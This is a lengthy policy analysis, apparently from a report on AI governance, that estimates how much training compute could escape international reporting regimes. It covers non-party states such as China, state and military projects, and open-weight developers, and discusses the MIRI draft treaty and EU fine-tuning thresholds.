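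A state that does not take part could support a large training run even with a small share of the world's chips. With 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2026, it would have 150,000. Running together for 90 days at 50% utilisation in 16-bit format, these could perform about 5.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly six times the Californian threshold. Few countries could bring so many chips together for one project, but an agreement covering 99% of the world's chips would not rule out a run of this size.

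### How fast China could supply itself

If China stayed out and the parties stopped selling it chips, its future capacity would depend largely on its own factories. Epoch AI judges those factories by Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for chip speed, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank quoted by Feith in a Hudson Institute article, puts Huawei lower, at 1% to 2% of American production.

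Even this output depends on foreign parts. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and Chinese manufacturers make little of it. About a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or obtained through smuggling, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. About half use slower memory, and Huawei designed them for the first stage of answering a prompt rather than for training. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That would still be a lot of chips if Nvidia's output keeps growing.

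Chinese developers have long preferred foreign hardware for training. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. They attribute this to unreliable software as well as a shortage of Chinese chips. This is changing, but it is hard to tell how fast. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, and Reuters later reported that Huawei chips had done some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" could mean the expensive first stage or the cheaper work that follows it, and Huawei did not say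 which.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how quickly a country can build with its own chips. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026 the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, which bases its estimates partly on company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. The total should reach 141,000 in early 2028. Horinger currently has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

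That is a small fraction of the frontier, but still a lot of computing power. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit format, Horinger could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, about 15 times the training compute of GPT-4. It would pass 10^24 FLOP, above which the MIRI draft bans training altogether, in about seven hours, and reach the Californian threshold in about a month. Huawei's large clusters have historically run less efficiently than this, but halving the utilisation would only double these times. Cutting off China's chip imports could therefore keep it well behind the leaders but still leave it able to exceed the thresholds in all of the laws and drafts.

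China might not need to make all its own chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile has about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for 2026. Beijing had allowed some H200s in but had not approved imports on a large scale. China's future capacity is therefore hard to forecast, because it depends on what the US and Chinese governments decide.

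### The argument for a chip coalition

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that its draft treaty could restrain states that never join it, provided that its members control the supply of chips. The treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until it can be built safely. Few companies make the essential parts for AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and three Korean and American companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The team concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce chips of the same quality.

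Members would stop exporting chips and the equipment to make them. An outsider could keep the chips it already had, but they would wear out and become obsolete. Renting chips from members would not help, because members would gather their chips into clusters and monitor what each one was doing. The team expects that an outsider could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time without large numbers of chips.

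The draft combines these controls with reasons to join. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer countries would get technical help and a discount on the cost of monitoring. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services. If they moved towards superintelligence, members would start with sanctions and could eventually disable or seize hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own AI clusters.

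The argument is strong for states with no chip industry, because they have no other supplier, but it is much weaker if China stays out. The team says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and expects the United States and China to be founding members. So the chip coalition is mainly a way to reduce the gap in reporting that remains once the two largest AI powers have agreed, and it offers no way to bring about that agreement.

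### What could go wrong

The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges many of the difficulties, including that researchers might move to a non-party. Few people know how to advance the frontier, so even a handful could make a large difference there. The team's draft agreement would forbid members' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, under threat of arrest, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. A monitoring system that only collected company reports would have none of these powers. An estimator who accepts the coalition argument should check whether the proposed arrangement includes them before assuming it would hold outsiders back at all.

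Non-members could also benefit from the agreement without sharing its costs. Companies outside it could sell cheaper AI services because they would have no safety rules to follow, and companies inside would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave. Smaller states might hesitate to join because monitoring non-members is expensive, particularly at the start, when there are more non-members to watch and fewer members to pay. The team responds that the United States and China would pay most of the early cost, and that import bans would remove the outsiders' price advantage. The bans would work better against a company that sells subscriptions than against one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

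The team also worries that progress in algorithms could let researchers outside the coalition train dangerous models with fewer chips, which in the extreme case could cancel the coalition's advantage. It expects this to take a state with few chips many years. That is plausible for a state trying to reach the frontier from far behind, but less reassuring on the fixed-capability test, where catch-up progress helps the outsider.

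Outsiders can also copy capabilities from members' models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Companies can do this through distillation, which chip controls do nothing to stop. If members halted development, outsiders would eventually run out of new capabilities to copy, but they could keep copying the old ones for as long as members offered those models to the public.

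Other critics doubt that a lead in chips can last. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attacks the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantage over China. A commenter in a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* on the forum LessWrong thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030. By then, the commenter argues, China might have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines while American companies run short of electricity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. Both forecasts imply that a coalition without China would keep its lead until roughly the end of the decade.

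Such a coalition would also depend on China for supplies. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that American chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. China could credibly threaten to answer a chip embargo by withholding these supplies, although it would probably suffer more from the exchange, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

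*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes a chip coalition for a different purpose from MIRI's. It argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Many of the same countries could belong to both coalitions, but Beijing would have little reason to join a scheme to restrain AI if it believed that the other members were using their control of chips to win a race.

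Smugglers also get around chip controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. A coalition that included China would close the largest market for smugglers, but a determined smaller state would need far fewer chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points to North Korea as an example of how the world can respond when a state defies international norms to pursue dangerous technology. North Korea still built nuclear weapons, although most countries imposed severe sanctions on it.

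## State-run and military projects

A country that joins a monitoring arrangement can still leave out its own projects through the gaps for government and military work described earlier. Its government loses little, since it can ask its own laboratories what they are doing, but the other members cannot see that work.

How much of a state's AI development would fall outside national reporting duties depends on how the state builds AI. It can train a model in its own laboratory, run a supercomputer that universities and firms share, pay a company under a defence contract, or own or direct a company that looks private.

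### How reports reach each kind of project

The United States has the best-documented example of government laboratories building their own models. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and connects its 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing. The programme had chosen 297 projects by the end of its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). A department fact sheet describes a shared library of models and AI agents that experts from all 17 laboratories are developing. No law requires a federal laboratory to tell anyone abroad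 about one of these models if it trains the model on its own computers and keeps it in-house.

A private company, Arcee AI, is developing the first of the programme's planned open-weight models. *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) states that Arcee secures the computing power, prepares the data, and trains and releases the model, while the national laboratories supply scientific material, define the research tasks and check the results. Arcee also invited infrastructure providers to offer extra training capacity, which suggests that it is not relying only on government machines. Although the model has a government name, Arcee would have to follow California's rules if the training passed 10^26 FLOP.

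Shared supercomputers are harder to classify because the owner and the developer are usually different. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that the University of Texas opened Horizon, which the National Science Foundation funds, to its first researchers in November 2026. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reports that Lux, the first Genesis Mission supercomputer, went live at Oak Ridge National Laboratory the same month. Any reporting duty falls on whoever trains the model. A start-up that trained on a public machine would have to file the same reports as if it had rented chips from Amazon, while a federal laboratory using the same machine would not have to file any. Operators of these machines normally allocate time to named projects, so a government could use its own records to tell its partners about large training runs.

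In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with four leading AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That is about 3% of the $7 billion cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus supercomputer, so it would pay for adapting existing models much more easily than for building a new frontier model. Outsiders who could read a company's reports would learn about the original model but might not learn about the military version, because the extra training is small and the contract may require secrecy.

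DeepSeek shows how hard it is to tell whether a state directs a company. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, that local officials told headhunters to stop approaching its staff, and that would-be investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first. These reports are good evidence that officials protect DeepSeek as a national asset, but they don't show that officials decide which models it trains. This distinction matters less for monitoring than it may seem, because a state-directed company in a country that is party to the agreement would owe the same reports as a private one, although its government would have less reason to punish it for cheating.

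### The public share of computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* sorted about 500 machines by owner. It counted a machine as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or university did. It counted as mixed any machine with owners from both sectors, and any private project that got more than a quarter of its funding from a government. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in March 2025, while the public sector's share fell from about 60% to about 15%. According to Epoch AI, public computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over this period, and private computing power grew by a factor of 2.7 a year.

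The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. It covers about half of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's. Governments tend to publicise their machines, so the dataset probably covers government machines much better than company ones. If so, the real public share in 2025 was below 15%.

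A lower limit assumes that the dataset included every public machine. Public machines made up 15% of its 1.1 million or so H100-equivalents, or roughly 170,000. At the earlier growth rate, this would have reached about 280,000 by the start of 2026, just under 2% of the world's 15 million. An upper limit assumes that the public share was also 15% worldwide, and that the public and private sectors both kept growing at their earlier rates. The public share would then have been about 11% at the start of 2026, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

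The lower end is easier to believe. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the largest known public machine in March 2025 and had the power of about 44,000 H100s. Reaching 1.7 million would take 38 machines of that size. Newer ownership figures also support a low estimate. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments, universities and all other companies, including the Chinese ones, held the remaining 29%. An estimate of 2% to 5% for openly known public machines seems reasonable. It leaves out secret machines and includes a great deal of capacity that scientists use for simulations and never for training AI.

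Governments can also use computers they don't own. Oracle agreed to give the Department of Energy access to its AI chips while the department's own machines were under construction, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that partners had committed more than $800 million to the Genesis Mission, including computing credits, access to models and direct funding. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that technology companies had put in $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits by October.

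Tencent's deal in Japan worked out at $80,000 for access to each B200 chip. If the mission spent its whole $2.4 billion at that price, it could rent 30,000 B200s, equivalent to 69,000 H100s and more powerful than El Capitan. The true number must be smaller because part of the money is for software, but an estimate based only on who owns the chips would still understate what the department can use.

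### Government machines next to commercial ones

The table compares some of the largest known government systems with Colossus 2. The last column shows the training compute each could supply in 90 days at 50% utilisation in 16-bit format, if its owner used it for nothing else.

| System | Who runs or hosts it | H100-equivalents | 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight, Qingdao | Chinese national supercomputing centre | 6,000 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
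| LineShine, Shenzhen | Chinese national supercomputing centre | About 21,000 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Equinox, Argonne (due in 2026) | US national laboratory | About 23,000 | 9 × 10^25 |
| El Capitan, Livermore | US national laboratory | 44,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | US national laboratory | About 230,000 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | About 1.2 million | 4.5 × 10^27 |

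Some of these figures are rough. Equinox will have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Solstice will have 100,000, and the table assumes that each chip is as fast as a B200. The estimate for Colossus 2 follows from Epoch AI's finding that Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

LineShine is officially the fastest supercomputer in the world, but that ranking, TOP500, measures performance on 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that scientists use for simulations. AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and LineShine has only general-purpose processors, without the specialised chips that make such work fast. Tom's Hardware reported that it came fourth on a mixed-precision test closer to AI training, with 7.92 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) against El Capitan's 16.7. The table's figure for LineShine is El Capitan's scaled by that ratio. The table may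 overstate what both Chinese machines could do, because developers have much less experience of training large models on hardware like theirs.

The gap in computing performance between the public and private sectors has widened quickly. In March 2025 El Capitan had 22% of the performance of Colossus, then the largest commercial system, and it now has about 4% of that of Colossus 2. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the leading public machines had been doubling about every 13 months. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic at about 1,037 megawatts.

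Solstice would narrow the gap for a while. At about a fifth of the present size of Colossus 2, it would put the Department of Energy roughly where it stood in early 2025 if commercial sites stopped growing in the meantime, but they will keep growing. The other new public machines are much smaller. Lux entered the November 2026 ranking in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

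Government machines are still large enough to matter. Every system in the table could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days, and El Capitan could pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 53 days. A laboratory would rarely give a whole supercomputer to one project, but a project using a tenth of El Capitan for 90 days would still get 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. State laboratories therefore add little to the blind spot when it is measured by capacity, but they could add much more on the fixed-capability test.

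### Whether state projects will separate from companies

A government would struggle to build a model at today's frontier alone. Harris and Harris note that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US federal government's discretionary budget. They think a national project to build superintelligence would cost significantly more than that each year. Government spending on AI has been much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same period.

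Governments also lack the people to run such a project. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including officials from dozens of departments and agencies, about how one might work. They concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to own the project, although the department has limited experience with the kind of supercomputer that trains modern AI. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the department could run the project day to day, because it can't deploy money and technical staff fast enough. Harris and Harris therefore expect a public-private partnership with the leading AI companies.

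The project's funding plan would leave some public traces. Private investors would pay for much of the project and earn returns from its products, such as a model that the project judged safe to sell. Selling that model in Europe would require notifying the European Commission.

Yet the same report contains the best argument for secrecy. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They want a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and a counterintelligence team that would disrupt rival projects abroad. One former cyber intelligence operator told them that superintelligence would be "a weapon for all intents and purposes". A government that took this view would be unlikely to send its training plans to an international body that shares them with Beijing. Readers can't check how far the companies have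 been penetrated, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and the published report has long redactions, but a government that believes the claim could still act on it.

A state can partner with a company and still keep the project secret, since companies can do classified work, as defence manufacturers have for generations. A secrecy clause could keep that work out of the company's reports, so even an estimator who is confident that states will depend on companies can't assume that monitors would hear of it.

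Procurement records so far support the prediction that states will depend on companies. AMD is building Lux and a second machine under a $1 billion deal with the Department of Energy. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in Solstice and Equinox. Another private developer, Reflection AI, will provide models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Even the congressional commission on China that made the best-known official call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in 2024, asked for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies.

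Official statements suggest that the laboratories may use and modify the models independently of the original developer. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* says the laboratories may need to run a model on their own computers, keep one version for years and adapt it to a specialised field without relying on an outside service. The Department of Energy (2026) has invited teams to fine-tune Genesis-Science-1 and later models for particular scientific fields and "mission needs". Once a laboratory has the weights, it can train the model further without the original developer knowing, so the developer's reports could be complete and honest but contain nothing about the modified model.

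Public records describe the projects that governments are willing to announce, but costs help in judging what else might exist. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that a system with a million H100-equivalents would cost about $25 billion in mid-2027 and need a gigawatt of power. The most expensive government machines in its dataset, El Capitan and Frontier, cost about $600 million each. A secret project on the scale of Colossus 2 would therefore cost about 40 times as much as any known government supercomputer, and would need chips from a handful of suppliers who would notice the order. A secret copy of El Capitan would be far easier to pay for and could still train a model above California's threshold.

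A frontier-sized project would most likely be known to a company and controlled by a government, while foreign governments might hear nothing about it. Smaller projects and military adaptations could stay out of company reports entirely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests, for a different purpose, that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest supercomputers and the total size of their infrastructure. This would help account for the hardware but would not identify the models. The reports would include machines that a company ran for the military, unless a contract exempted them.

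### Claims of secret computing centres

Chinese supercomputer owners stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 ranking in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, strongly suspects that China has several more machines above one exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic than it publicly discusses. Morgan names two, OceanLight in Qingdao and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with theoretical peaks of 1.5 and 2.05 exaflops respectively. LineShine makes the suspicion more credible because it had never appeared in the ranking before it entered in first place in June 2026. It kept that place in the November edition (TOP500, 2026).

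This is good evidence that China can build a record-breaking machine before announcing it, but much weaker evidence of a large hidden AI programme. Morgan mentions weapons design and general science as reasons for China to build such machines, and both rely heavily on 64-bit simulation. Ten more machines like OceanLight would add only 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the world total at the start of 2026. Five unannounced machines the size of LineShine would add about 0.7%. A hidden cluster of specialised AI chips could be much larger, but a list of scientific supercomputers is not evidence for or against one.

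Harris and Harris cite funding rather than hardware. They suggest that a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure could be the first decisive move towards a national superintelligence project. They value it at about $275 billion, a figure that adjusts for lower prices in China. At the ordinary exchange rate they give, it is worth about $137 billion, which is the better guide for anything China has to buy abroad, including foreign chips. Their source is an announcement by the Bank of China, a state-owned bank. Finance of this kind can go to many companies with ordinary commercial plans, so it is weak evidence of a single national project and no evidence of a military one.

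An estimator can use a claim about a secret centre if it gives a location, a type of chip and a rough number of chips, because the estimator can convert those details into H100-equivalents and others can check them, for instance with satellite images. OceanLight meets that standard. For the machines that Morgan suspects but does not name, an allowance of up to 1% of world capacity would be generous. A budget announcement or a report of confiscated passports is a reason to look harder at a country, but there is no sound way to convert it into a number of chips.

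## Developers of open-weight models

Many developers of open-weight models have no legal duty to report their work, even though they put it online for anyone to download. They fall outside the reporting laws in three ways, which people often confuse when discussing open models.

- Some original developers train a model from scratch but use too little compute to reach a threshold, or qualify for an exemption.
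- Fine-tuners adjust a model that someone else has published, usually for a narrow purpose, and add too little training to count as its developer.
- Other developers want a powerful general model of their own and start from published weights to save money. They skip most of the training compute that a threshold would have counted.

Counting everyone who fine-tunes a model would put an enormous number of developers outside any national reporting duty, almost all of them unimportant. Developers that train models from scratch are few enough to list by name. It is hardest to estimate how much developers that start from published weights could build, because the number of chips they own is a poor guide to how capable their models could be.

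### Original developers below the thresholds

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in the lead on 3 December 2026. The best American model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key releases for the year up to August, all from Moonshot or Z.ai, another Chinese company. Counting Chinese companies and open-weight developers separately as outside a monitoring arrangement would therefore count some companies twice.

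Until recently, these models were trained with too little compute to fall under the reporting laws. Epoch AI estimates that the leading open-weight models released between July 2025 and January 2026 took 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about half the EU threshold. They include Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took about 11 times as much compute to train, though Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. If the estimates are roughly right, two models of nearly the same ability fell on opposite sides of the EU threshold.

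Publishing weights doesn't always go with low compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which it published in 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the newest Chinese models may also have crossed the EU line. A formula in the European Commission's guidelines gives a rough check:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 104 billion active parameters, so it would have passed 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than K2 used. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (genaiassembling) gives DeepSeek's V4 Pro 49 billion active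 parameters, so that model would have needed 34 trillion tokens to pass the same threshold.

Moonshot probably has to notify the EU about K3 if it offers the model there, while DeepSeek is closer to the notification threshold. Neither is likely to have to report to California, because K3 would have needed 160 trillion training tokens to reach the state's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Both presumably have to file details of their public chatbots with Chinese authorities, but other governments may never see those filings.

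Developers of free and open-source models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP don't have to keep technical documentation ready for the EU's AI Office, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. These exemptions apply only if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, so a developer that demands a separate licence from companies with many users doesn't qualify. In the United States, the secret federal framework reportedly did not cover open models as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

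### Fine-tuners and the one-third rule

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosts more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey. More than 170,000 of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen models. The site gained about 530,000 models in the first seven months of 2026, or 2,500 a day.

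Few people use most of these models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Many are just compressed copies of existing models or conversions to other file formats. Epoch AI had identified only 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, with another 22 that it could not rule out, and it does not count fine-tuned versions separately. An estimate that counted fine-tuned versions would put the share of unreported models close to 100%, whatever the laws required.

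Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model in principle becomes its provider, and has to report the modified model separately, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's test for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. It chose a fraction over a fixed amount because the same extra data takes more compute to learn on a larger model, so a fixed amount would treat similar modifications differently.

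Suppose a company publishes a model that took just over 10^25 FLOP to train. The 2,000-chip cluster from the earlier example could perform a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in 19 to 20 days. The first three rows of the table show what happens when another company trains the model further, and the last two start from smaller models.

| Original model (FLOP) | Extra training (FLOP) | Extra as share of original | Total (FLOP) | Result for the modifier |
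|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10^21 | 0.01% | 10^25 | No duty |
| 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 20% | 1.2 × 10^25 | No duty |
| 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 40% | 1.4 × 10^25 | Becomes a provider and must notify |
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 31% | 1.05 × 10^25 | No duty, although the total exceeds 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 50% | 6 × 10^24 | Becomes a provider but need not notify |

In the fourth row, neither company has to notify. The original developer stayed below 10^25 FLOP and the modifier stayed below a third, but together they produced a model above the threshold. If three companies in turn each added 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a 10^25 FLOP model, the result would contain almost twice the original compute, though none of the three would have used more than a third of it. The guidelines don't cover such a chain of modifications. They are not binding, and the one-third figure is only an indication, so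 the Commission could still decide that one of these companies was a provider, if it found out about the model.

If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for one without. The 2,000-chip cluster could reach the lower threshold in under five hours, so a modifier can come under the Act much sooner if the original developer keeps its compute figure secret.

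The Commission accepts that few modifications now meet the one-third test. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking because it expects companies to spend more compute on modifying models over time.

### Starting from published weights

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute. By the formula above, training Kimi K2 on a further billion tokens of medical text, roughly 750 million words, would take about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/15,500 of the original. The 2,000-chip cluster could do it in about a minute and a half. A company would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed a third.

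Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards it for succeeding, can take much more compute. DeepSeek used it to build its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for the May 2025 version of R1, so the extra training took about 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 21% of the original. It raised the score on the Capabilities Index from 133 to 142. This 9-point gain is slightly larger than the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

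DeepSeek built R1 from its own model, V3, but V3's weights were public, so another company with the right skills could have tried the same. A group with 200 H100s would have needed about 193 days to repeat V3's training and 41 days to add the equivalent of R1's. One pair of estimates can't show what is typical, and the difference between two rounded figures is imprecise, but these estimates suggest that a developer can gain a great deal of capability without exceeding the one-third limit.

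Published weights weaken the use of chip counts as an upper limit on what outsiders could build. The limit holds for a developer that starts from nothing, but one that starts from published weights does not have to repeat the original training, so its own chips limit only what it can add. This will apply to the American national laboratories that adapt Genesis-Science-1 to their own purposes, and it would apply to a defence ministry that downloaded Kimi K3.

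Established companies build on other companies' weights too. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. Some were only compressed copies or adaptations to particular chips, so fewer companies did serious further training than this suggests. Still, an American developer's compute figures can leave out most of the work that went into its model.

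Under the EU rules, a developer that becomes a provider must count the compute used to train any weights it built on, but not the compute used to train a model it distilled. This gives a company that can choose between the two methods a small legal reason to prefer distillation, in addition to the commercial ones.

### How many months behind

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones determines how soon everyone who can run published weights gets a new capability. Several groups measured this lag in 2026.

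Raschka takes an open model's score on a general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does something similar for every day from January to May and averages the results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own tests of cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists separate results for cyber skills and for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

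| Source | Models and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, 3 December | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index, 3 December | 6 months |
| 凤凰网 | Leading open models, overall ranking | 2–5 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general index, January to May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months |
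| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of method. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is statistically significantly better. If it required the open model to have the higher score, its average lag would rise from four months to six. Estimates also depend on the date of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

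The shorter estimates probably understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's method, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least four months behind and probably six. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3's cyber skills. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

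For planning, it is sensible to assume that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed model available to the public, with the upper half of that range more likely for cyber skills. They are further behind the true frontier, because leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. The lag shows no clear trend. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag had risen slightly from an average of three months.

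A half-year lag gives others little time to prepare while a company holds back a dangerous model. On the fixed-capability test, published models already cause concern. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with enough hardware can run that model without asking permission or telling anyone.

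### Publication as a form of disclosure

An open-weight developer can argue that it doesn't need to report because it has already made the information public. This is a good argument when applied to the finished model. An EU notification must state the training compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate, and readers of the Kimi K2 technical report can work out the same number themselves. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives more detail, describing a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and 896 "experts" (specialised parts of the model, 16 of which work on each token). Anyone who downloads the weights can check that description against the files.

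Outsiders can also test the model as much as they like. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model when it came out. A government can run such tests on its own machines, with no help from the developer and no treaty with the developer's country. It can't test a non-party's closed models this way. Published weights are more useful than a report to a regulator who only wants to know what a model can do once it exists.

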